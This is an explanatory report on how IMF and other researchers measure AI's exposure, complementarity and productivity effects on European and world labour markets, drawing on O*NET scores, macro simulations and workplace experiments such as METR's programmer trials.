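To measure complementarity, Pizzinelli and colleagues again used O*NET. They chose 11 of its 57 descriptions of working conditions, added how much education and training a job requires, and grouped these measures into six components. The scores below for the judge and the clerk are invented to show how the calculation works.

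| Component | What raises the score | Judge | Clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 85 | 55 |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for results and for others' health | 45 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors or close to other people | 30 | 35 |
| Criticality | Serious errors, frequent and independent decisions | 85 | 50 |
| Routine | Little existing automation, unstructured work | 75 | 50 |
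| Skills | Long education and training | 100 | 40 |
| Average, divided by 100 | | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The actual scores range from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The judge scores above the median and the clerk below it, partly because of what people will accept. Most societies would not let software sentence someone without supervision, however well it reads case law, but few people would mind if software filed the judgment.

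Pizzinelli and colleagues then lower each occupation's exposure according to its complementarity:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − 0.31))

If the judge and the clerk both start with an exposure of 0.9, the judge's adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55, and the clerk's is 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77. For the figures that ministers saw, the IMF more simply split the exposed occupations into those above and below the median complementarity.

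Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they used judgment to choose the components. They tested their choice by leaving out one component at a time. With all six, more exposed occupations tend to be slightly more complementary (a correlation of 0.17), but without the skills component they tend to be less complementary (−0.21). The claim that AI will help many of the most exposed workers therefore depends heavily on the assumption that long training makes it easier to work with AI.

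### Who is in the 60 percent

If AI complements workers in only half of the exposed jobs, roughly three in ten workers in advanced Europe are in exposed jobs where replacement is more likely. The Dublin paper does not include this calculation. For advanced economies worldwide, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimate that 27 percent of workers are in exposed jobs with high complementarity and 33 percent in those with low complementarity. The low-complementarity share ranges from about 26 to 46 percent across countries.

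Melina (2024) later used stronger language for the same figure, writing in an IMF blog post, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies. The method measures the share of workers in occupations that rank above the median for exposure and below the median for complementarity. Because both cut-offs are medians, it doesn't support an estimate of how many jobs are endangered.

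The 60 percent figure covers the IMF's "advanced Europe", which has 27 countries like the EU but a different membership. It includes the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. Four EU members, Poland, Romania, Hungary and Bulgaria, are instead in "emerging Europe" with Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and several Balkan countries. The IMF weights these averages by working-age population, so Russia and Turkey count for much more than Bulgaria in the 45 percent figure for emerging Europe.

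The four emerging members have about a sixth of the EU's population. If 45 percent of workers there and 60 percent in the rest of the EU are highly exposed, the EU average is between 57 and 58 percent. Leaving out the UK, which has an unusually high share, would lower the average a little further. The difference is small, but the main figure did not cover those four countries, and their finance ministers might have wanted to know that.

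The Department of Finance in Ireland, which hosted the ministers, estimated that 63 percent of the country's employment is relatively exposed to AI, according to *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026). The department used the same kind of scores and the same median split.

### Women, graduates and young people

To compare groups of workers, Pizzinelli and colleagues used detailed surveys from the United States, the UK, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, none of which is in the EU. The patterns were similar in most of these countries, which makes it plausible that they hold in Europe, but Cazzaniga and colleagues caution that other countries may differ.

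In the United States, 68 percent of women work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 51 percent of men. The gap is wider in Brazil, at 52 percent of women and 32 percent of men. More men do manual work, which scores low for exposure, while more women work in services and retail. In India, the share is lower for women (24 percent) than for men (28 percent) because many women there work in agriculture. Women are also more likely than men to be clerks, whose jobs have low complementarity, or professionals, whose jobs have high complementarity. The Dublin paper therefore predicts that women will face both more risk and more opportunity.

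About 90 percent of university graduates in most of the six countries are in highly exposed occupations, mainly as professionals. The UK figures show how education changes the type of exposure:

| UK workers | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle school or less | 17% | 26% |
| University degree | over 50% | 36% |

British graduates are much more likely than the least educated workers to have a job in which AI could help them, but they are also more likely to have one that AI could take over. The Dublin paper's reassurance about graduates depends more on their ability to change occupations than on the jobs they hold. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that when graduates in the UK and Brazil left exposed jobs with low complementarity for another occupation, more than a third went to jobs with high complementarity. Workers without a degree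 made that move less often. But few people were changing jobs because of AI at the time. If many clerks and analysts looked for new work at once, they would compete for the same openings.

Age has no consistent effect in these data. The youngest workers are generally less exposed than people in mid-career, but their exposed jobs are less likely to be ones that AI complements. A trainee who drafts documents for a lawyer has less responsibility and makes fewer decisions than the lawyer, and both of these raise the complementarity score. The Dublin paper's concern about entry-level jobs fits this pattern, though O*NET scores whole occupations and doesn't separate junior lawyers from senior ones.

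### The AI preparedness index

Exposure scores describe occupations. The IMF's preparedness index describes countries, and Cazzaniga and colleagues built it to assess how easily each could adopt AI. According to the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a guide to the data, it covers 174 countries as of 2023 and has four parts:

- **Digital infrastructure:** internet access and its cost, secure servers, online public services and similar measures.
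- **Human capital and labour market policies:** education, digital skills, retraining, social protection and the flexibility of wages.
- **Innovation and economic integration:** research spending, AI-related patents and publications, credit, tariffs and the movement of people and capital.
- **Regulation and ethics:** how well the law adapts to digital business, and how effective and accountable the government is.

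The IMF rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. It averages the indicators within each part and then averages the four parts.

Some of the indicators are poorly suited to AI in 2026. The digital infrastructure part includes fixed telephone lines and postal reliability, but not data centres or access to advanced chips. None of the four parts measures how many firms use AI. Several of the business surveys behind the index appear to date from 2017 to 2019, so "2023" refers to the latest data available at the time.

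The index also gives a country a higher score if individual firms set wages than if unions and employers bargain centrally, a judgment about labour policy that European ministers might dispute. The IMF reasons that flexible pay helps firms adopt AI, though it acknowledges in its guide that central bargaining can encourage employers to retrain their staff. This lowers the scores of countries with strong collective bargaining, including some that adopt technology quickly.

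Cazzaniga and colleagues supported the index's relevance by showing that its parts correlate with the share of people working in information and communication. That is a reasonable check on digital development in general, but it doesn't show that a higher score leads to more use of AI. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries because it relies partly on people's perceptions. The Dublin paper nonetheless presented the scores in a bar chart, mislabelled "Percent of GDP".

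### What the scores cannot predict

An employment ministry can use exposure scores to decide which occupations to watch and where to survey workers first. The ranking is fairly robust for this purpose. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that Felten's scores correlate positively with most other measures, including one that covers only language models, but negatively with their reconstruction of a measure by Goldman Sachs economists.

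The ministry can't use the scores to predict whether jobs will disappear, when, or how many, because they leave out the price of AI, the speed of adoption and the demand for what workers produce. Even jobs with high complementarity can still be lost. If AI lets a judge decide twice as many cases and the number of cases stays the same, the courts will need half as many judges. The calculation also assumes a fixed set of occupations, although Hrynczuk cites an estimate by the economist David Autor that 60 percent of current US jobs did not exist in the 1940s.

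O*NET also describes American jobs, so by using it for Europe the IMF assumes that a clerk in Sofia does the same work as a clerk in Chicago. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a study from the Polish institute IBS, instead uses the tasks that workers in each country do. It finds much lower exposure in low-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. The differences within Europe are probably smaller, but the IMF's figure for emerging Europe may still be too high.

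The scores are also old. Felten and colleagues described AI as of 2020 and covered software that finds patterns and makes predictions. They deliberately left out AI that acts autonomously or controls robots. Today's AI agents are closer to what they left out. Because the scores are relative, progress matters only if it changes the order of occupations. Better robots could do that by moving manual jobs up the ranking.

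Newer AI is a bigger threat to the complementarity scores. Pizzinelli and colleagues expected the protection they measured to weaken as AI became more accurate and people trusted it more, and they added a weight, *w*, to represent this:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − *w* × (complementarity − 0.31))

At *w* = 1, the judge in the example scores 0.55 and the clerk 0.77. At *w* = 0.5, the scores rise to 0.72 and 0.84, and the gap between them halves. At *w* = 0, both scores return to 0.9.

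A single weight is too simple because some kinds of protection should last longer than others. The law requires a human judge, and that protection lasts until the law changes. Long training protects a worker only as long as AI needs an expert to direct and check it. Accountants train for years, yet the Irish government's research on AI already listed them among the jobs at risk, along with telephone salespeople, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Because the skills component strongly affects the results, the IMF's estimate that AI will complement half of exposed jobs is probably too optimistic for the AI of late 2026.

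### Scores that include actual use

A newer approach is to look at what people use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined estimates of what language models could do with records of how people use Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They counted only work-related use and gave more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely than to tasks they do with its help.

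Theoretical exposure to AI is much higher than observed exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent, according to a news summary, *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*. Firms may be slow to adopt AI, or the theoretical scores may be too high. Usage records alone aren't enough to tell which, and they cover only one company's customers, who may not be typical.

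The most exposed workers on this measure are more likely to be older, female, highly educated and well paid, according to a summary in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026). The IMF also finds that women and graduates are more exposed, but Pizzinelli and colleagues found no pattern by age.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined both approaches in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which use three theoretical measures, including Felten's, and two measures of observed use, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranked 831 occupations on each measure, took the median rank for theory and the median rank for use, and sorted the occupations into four groups from low to very high. This avoids depending on one company's data or one old set of scores. But the groups still show only how exposed occupations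 are relative to each other, and BLS does not separate jobs that AI helps from jobs it replaces. BLS also says that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, and the same warning would have been useful beside the 60 percent figure in Dublin.

Even a good ranking of occupations doesn't capture much of the variation in how much people use AI. The investment firm Apollo (2026) cites a US survey by Bick and others in which existing exposure measures explained only about half of the differences in AI adoption between workers. Individual differences accounted for much of the rest, so one clerk may use AI all day while another with the same score never uses it.

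## Simulations of who gains between and within countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses the IMF's exposure scores and preparedness index to simulate how much different countries gain from AI. The Dublin paper relies on this simulation for its warning that some countries will gain much more than others and for its figure of nearly 4 percent for world output. A second IMF study, which the Dublin paper does not cite, simulated inequality within the UK and found that AI could make wages more equal but wealth much less equal.

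### How the global model works

A *general equilibrium model* is a set of equations describing households, firms, governments and central banks. Economists solve the equations together, so that supply equals demand in every market. If AI makes German insurers more productive, for example, they invest more and pay their staff more. The staff then buy more Polish furniture, and wages, interest rates and exchange rates shift until all the markets balance again. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the simulated economy with AI and without it.

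Cerutti and colleagues used the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF). Their version divides the world into eight groups of countries, each with three sectors. The first sells goods and services, such as food and cars, across borders. The second covers mostly local services, such as healthcare and construction. The third contains traded industries especially exposed to AI, including finance, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals.

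AI enters the model as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which the economists set in advance for each region:

TFP gain in a region = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × region's exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × benchmark country's exposure) × access

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations above the median exposure score. Access, meaning the availability of chips, data centres and AI technology, equals 1 when nothing restricts it. The benchmark gains came from earlier IMF simulations for the UK, in which TFP rose by 1.3 or 3.4 percent over ten years. Rescaled to the United States, these gains are 1.5 percent in a low scenario and 4.3 percent in a high one.

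Much of the divergence between countries comes from this formula, before the model is run. The United States has a preparedness score of 0.77 and the low-income group about 0.35, and fewer people in poor countries work in exposed occupations. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives low-income countries less than a third of the American productivity gain. The study does not test whether half the preparedness score means half the gain, although it is reasonable to think that poor internet access and weak institutions will hold countries back. Misch and colleagues found no reliable link between AI adoption and computer use or education in Europe.

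### Gains by region

The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than it would have been without AI.

| Region | High scenario | Low scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies, including the UK | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
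| Emerging Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| World | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, and the EU and Switzerland gain about 1.6 times as much. The Dublin paper's claim that advanced economies could gain "more than double" what low-income countries do describes the extreme case, which compares the United States with the rest of the world, a residual group of mostly poor countries.

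The Dublin paper also gave ministers only the high scenario for the world, while its estimate for Europe, a TFP gain of about 1 percent over five years, is closer to the low scenario. World TFP rises by 0.6 percent over five years in the low scenario and by 1.8 percent in the high one, and Europe does somewhat better than the world average in both. The two headline figures, 1 percent for Europe and 4 percent for the world, therefore reflect different degrees of optimism. The high scenario is still not extreme. Cerutti and colleagues compare it to the contribution of information technology to American productivity between 1995 and 2006. The World Trade Organization is more optimistic and projects that AI will raise world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*.

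The model produces some results that are not built into the formula. Extra investment is the main reason that a TFP gain of 2.4 percent becomes an output gain of nearly 4 percent. Low-income countries start with less than a third of the American productivity gain but end up with half the American output gain, so trade and investment also seem to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries' gains. Exchange rates may help explain this. In the model, AI makes local services such as education and healthcare cheaper, especially in rich countries, and the currencies of rich countries lose some of their real value, which makes their exports cheaper for other countries.

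In another simulation, Cerutti and colleagues halved access to AI for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Output gains in those countries fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. They left European access unchanged at 1. They did not publish a simulation of Europe being cut off from American AI, although the model could estimate the loss and this is one of the Dublin paper's main concerns.

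They also raised the preparedness of poorer countries to that of the best performer in their group, for instance from 0.50 to 0.63 in emerging Asia. The gap narrowed but remained large. The formula guarantees some narrowing, so this is weak evidence that preparedness policies work. The Bank for International Settlements' *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025) covers 56 economies, but it also uses the IMF's index to measure preparedness, so it is not an independent check.

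Growth did become more concentrated in 2026, though for other reasons. The IMF found in October that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in April, according to the Associated Press article *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The IMF attributed the shift to demand for AI equipment and a war that had raised oil prices. Countries that sell chips gain from this demand whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, and they could lose that gain quickly if the investment boom ended.

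### Differences within Europe

In GIMF, the EU and Switzerland are a single region of 28 countries, so the modelled 4.4 percent gain is for the region as a whole. The Dublin paper's claim that similar divergence is likely within Europe is an inference from preparedness scores.

The formula gives a rough estimate of that divergence. Denmark has the EU's highest preparedness score, 0.78, and Hungary the lowest, 0.56. If the two countries were equally exposed, Denmark's productivity gain would be about 40 percent larger. If their shares of highly exposed workers instead matched the IMF's regional averages, 60 percent for advanced Europe (Denmark) and 45 percent for emerging Europe (Hungary), Denmark's gain would be about 85 percent larger.

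Misch and colleagues estimate that Luxembourg gains over four times as much as Romania. Their country-by-country estimates support the Dublin paper's inference better than the preparedness scores do, but the difference between Luxembourg and Romania comes mostly from wages. A government can improve its digital networks in a few years, but it can't close a wage gap with Luxembourg that quickly.

### Wages and wealth within a country

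GIMF does not measure inequality within countries. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli studied it in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), using a different model based on a survey of 28,588 British workers and their assets. About 60 percent of workers near the top of the income distribution were in highly exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent near the bottom. These percentages are not comparable with the Dublin paper's because they count only the most exposed occupations, which cover 30 percent of hours worked. Top earners also owned the most wealth and held more of it in shares and other risky assets.

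In the model, AI affects people's incomes in three ways. It takes over some of their tasks, which lowers their wages. It makes the whole economy more productive, which raises everyone's wages. And it increases the demand for capital, which raises the income of people who own it. The first two are visible in the wage equation:

wage = share of tasks people still do × occupation's weight in the economy × total output ÷ number of workers in the occupation

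Suppose analysts do 70 percent of the tasks in their occupation and AI reduces this to 60 percent, while total output grows by 10 percent. Their wage is multiplied by 60/70 × 1.10, so it falls by about 6 percent. Cleaners, whose tasks AI doesn't affect, earn 10 percent more, and the wage gap narrows. But if the analysts own shares and the cleaners don't, the analysts may still be better off overall.

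The table gives the simulated changes. The first column covers the automation of routine work from 1980 to 2014, and the others cover AI from 2014 to 2048. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 100, where one person has everything.

| | Past automation | AI, basic version | AI that complements some workers | AI, firms choose how much to use |
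| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage Gini, points | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini, points | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital's share of income, points | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In all three AI simulations, wage inequality falls and wealth inequality rises a lot. The average wage barely changes, even when output grows by a fifth, because nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Wage inequality barely falls when AI complements some workers, because high earners hold the jobs that AI is most likely to help. If AI also makes the workers it helps more productive overall, the average wage rises by 1.6 percent, but inequality changes by the same amount as before.

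According to the Dublin paper, changes in relative wages will increase income inequality. This study suggests they will reduce it, though top incomes still rise because of capital. The distinction matters to a finance ministry because retraining can help someone whose wage has fallen but does little about a gap that comes from owning shares.

Rockall and colleagues assume the 5.5-point rise in capital's share. They copied it from the automation of 1980 to 2014, which is partly why AI and past automation have such similar effects on wealth in their simulations. They derive the 10.2-point rise in the last column from a simulation in which firms use more AI because it replaces expensive workers and so saves them more. That result assumes that the cost of adopting AI will fall by 80 percent by 2048, a figure they took from the price of industrial robots. *Global Economic and Financial Implications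 of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of running some leading AI models has already fallen by more than 99 percent. Adopting AI also means reorganising the firm, which is still expensive, but the 80 percent assumption looks too cautious.

Capital owners gain so much partly because savings in the model do not grow enough to meet the new demand for capital. If savings did, returns would rise less and workers would keep more of the benefit.

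The biggest omission is unemployment. Workers in the model lose tasks and pay but never their jobs, and they can't change occupation. At the Bangkok meetings in October, Georgieva said she expected AI to have a positive net effect on jobs but worried about young people who would once have had routine professional jobs "now serving coffee in Starbucks" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). If many displaced professionals looked for service work, they could hold down the wages of the low earners who do best in the simulation. The model also leaves out new occupations, which could raise wages.

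### The IMF's scenario exercise

The IMF has also explored much faster change than either model covers. In December 2025, it held a two-day workshop with an economics group at the University of Virginia. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups to discuss two scenarios, written with the Windfall Trust, for the next five years. The groups first assumed that governments would keep their current policies, then discussed how governments might respond. Barhoumi and colleagues published the conclusions in April 2026.

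Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies. It was much faster than the median economic forecast, though forecasters such as the AI Futures Project have since moved closer to it. The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt AI. In *baseline diffusion*, regulation, licensing, public opposition and a lack of infrastructure slow adoption. In *runaway diffusion*, firms adopt AI almost everywhere with little supervision, and robots build more robots.

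Participants expected higher productivity and output in both scenarios, with larger gains in the runaway one. In the baseline, lightly regulated industries pull ahead of the rest. Advanced economies, especially the United States, gain most, but they may face stronger political resistance because more of their workers are exposed to AI.

In the simulations, rapid adoption displaces office and factory workers. Under slower adoption, licences and unions protect older workers, while younger people have more trouble finding jobs and some stop looking. Participants also expected cities with AI firms and data centres to draw capital and talent from weaker regions.

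People who lose their jobs to AI may default on their loans, which would hurt banks. Firms that borrow to build data centres could find their equipment obsolete before it has paid for itself. Workshop participants also heard that interest rates could rise as soon as investors expect rapid growth, years before the growth arrives. Highly indebted governments would then pay more interest before they collected more tax. At the time, real interest rates gave little sign that investors expected rapid growth.

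The exercise produced no estimates of growth, job losses or defaults, so these are expert judgements about what would follow from the scenarios. The scenarios already assumed some of these outcomes. In the runaway scenario, AI is displacing many jobs, and in the baseline, disappointed investors turn on heavily indebted AI firms in 2027. The groups could trace the consequences of these events but could not show that the events were likely. The exercise is most useful to ministries for finding weak points, such as unemployment insurance that depends on people having had steady jobs.

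### From divergence to conflict

The Dublin paper also warns that uneven gains within and between countries could raise the risk of social unrest or conflict. It cites no evidence for this, and neither IMF model includes politics or violence.

The simulated divergence between countries is a weak basis for the warning, because every region gains and the differences build up slowly. If the average American is 20 times as rich as the average person in a low-income country, the high scenario would raise that ratio to about 20.5 after ten years. Ordinary differences in growth often change such ratios by more. Participants in the scenario exercise suggested that competition for the energy and raw materials AI needs could lead to international tension more directly, but this too was a judgement.

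Unrest within countries is more plausible. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI to the opening of trade, which brought large overall gains while millions of people lost their livelihoods, Kurtenbach reported. Rockall and colleagues note that job disruption and widening wealth gaps could create political resistance that slows the adoption of AI. In their simulation, slower adoption would reduce both the gains and the inequality. The risk of unrest probably depends more on how many people lose their jobs, how suddenly, and whether they live in the same places than on the size of the wealth gap. Neither model simulates these aspects of job loss.

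## Workplace experiments with AI

The IMF's 1 percent estimate uses Acemoglu's figure of a 27 percent saving in labour costs, an average from early trials with AI tools. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover harder work and better tools, and their results vary widely. In one, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. In another, programmers with AI agents wrote up to 30 percent more code, but their firms completed few, if any, additional projects.

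### How an experiment isolates AI's effect

It is misleading to compare people who use AI with people who don't, because the keenest and most capable workers may take it up first. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, the two groups will on average be alike in skill and motivation, so AI is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance. Researchers can also toss the coin for each task, so that the same person does some tasks with AI and others without. The effect is then:

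change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

If tasks take 90 minutes with AI and 120 minutes without it, the change is −25 percent. Researchers also report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, AI may have made no difference.

Companies seldom let researchers choose at random who gets a new tool, but they often introduce one in stages. Suppose one office gets AI in March, and its output per worker rises from 100 to 125 by June. In an office still waiting for the tool, output per worker rises from 100 to 110 over the same period. The second office shows roughly how much the first would have grown without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is 15 points, not 25. This works only if the two offices would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If managers gave AI to their fastest-growing office first, the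 estimate will be too high.

### Where the 27 percent comes from

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. According to the summary by Misch and colleagues, those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster and the quality of their writing was 18 percent higher.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced a GPT-based assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, with a 34 percent improvement among novice and low-skilled agents. Misch and colleagues list the study as a randomised trial, but the company in fact introduced the assistant in stages.

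Misch and colleagues describe Acemoglu's 27 percent as an average of three estimates, but the 40 percent for writing and the 14 percent for customer support alone average exactly 27. Including the best-known programming trial, in which people with GitHub Copilot finished 56 percent faster, would have raised the average to about 37 percent.

The average also mixes time savings with gains in output per hour. An agent who resolves 14 percent more issues per hour spends about 12 percent less time on each (1 − 1/1.14), so a consistent average would be 26 percent. This correction is trivial, but the estimate for the whole European economy also relies heavily on press releases and support chats, which is a more serious weakness.

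The least skilled workers gained most in other early trials too. When consultants used GPT-4, those who started below average improved by 43 percent and those above average by 17 percent. The growth formula uses a single saving for every worker, so it leaves out this difference.

### Experienced programmers who slowed down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested people at the experienced end of the range. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers averaged five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

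The programmers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could skip using AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

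Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share giving instructions, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They lost the most time on tasks they already knew well, which fits the pattern in the earlier trials. The measured time also included making the changes that reviewers asked for, so a quick but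 sloppy draft would not have counted as a saving.

By contrast, participants in the Copilot trial wrote a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Becker and colleagues argue that this is unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs. But their own trial was small, and they caution that programmers could gain a lot on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial's most useful result for economists may be the gap of about 40 points between what the programmers believed and what happened, since so many claims about AI at work rely on workers' own reports.

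### When few people want to work without AI

From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out whole programming tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new ones took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on the time taken.

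The design had largely stopped working, because many programmers no longer wanted to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

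*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the same data. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent and finds speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the task and the programmer. An attempt to account for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, gives a speed-up of 20 percent.

Workers report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for less important tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart that would once have taken days. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, claimed the smallest gains.

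METR has since compared an older model with a newer one, which avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (giving an AI model additional training). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

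A change of model alone therefore cut the time by 45 percent, well above the 27 percent in the IMF's calculation. But the pilot tested only one task, which suits AI because a program's running time is easy to measure. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot also can't show the total saving.

### AI agents in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software from the first line of code to the finished product, whereas METR measured the time individuals spent on tasks. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.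 They studied assistants, which suggest code to a programmer, separately from agents.

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No clear change | No clear change, at most +12% |

All three coding gains from agents are statistically significant, but among the gains from assistants, only the rise in saved changes is. The percentages are averages across whole firms, including staff who hardly used the tools, so regular users probably gained more.

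Much of the extra code got held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, made more comments and asked for revisions more often. Chen and Stratton checked whether completed tasks had become bigger, which would hide a gain in output, but found no sign that they had. They also found no clear effect on jobs. They can rule out that agents reduced a firm's total employment by more than 2.9 percent, though their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise.

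Faros AI, another company that tracks programmers' work, found a similar pattern when it followed 22,000 developers, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. Individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per submission all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros didn't run an experiment, so other changes at these firms may have contributed.

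### From a saving on tasks to a saving for the firm

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) uses Acemoglu's framework to forecast AI's effect on the United States. According to *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), the forecast assumes that current tools save about 25 percent of labour costs on the tasks they affect, and that this could rise to 40 percent.

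An invented insurance company shows how a 25 percent saving shrinks on its way to the accounts. Its staff work 1,000 hours a week.

| Step | Calculation | Hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that AI could help with | 40% of 1,000 | 400 |
| Work for which staff use AI | Half of 400 | 200 |
| Time saved on that work | 25% of 200 | 50 |
| Left after extra checking by supervisors | 50 − 15 | 35 |
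| Freed time that the company can put to use | 60% of 35 | 21 |

The company saves 21 hours, or 2.1 percent of its working time. If labour makes up 60 percent of its costs, total costs fall by about 1.3 percent, not counting the cost of the AI.

The first two steps are the largest. Claims handlers also telephone customers, visit damaged houses and sit in meetings, and they won't use AI every time it could help. The growth formula accounts for these two steps but not the last two.

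Trials usually count the time workers spend checking their own AI output, but not the time their supervisors spend checking it. How much checking the output needs depends on the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. Better models still need checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

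The last step is for the company to use the time saved. If 30 people each save a few minutes a day, it can't easily cut a job or take on another contract.

Bottlenecks matter most when a firm wants to produce more instead of spending less. Suppose a software team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. An AI agent raises the number written to 130, but the team can finish only 110. If changes written with AI also take 5 percent longer to review, the reviewers can handle only about 105. The team's output then rises by 5 percent, although the tool makes coding 30 percent more productive, at least until the team hires reviewers or trusts AI to do some of the reviewing.

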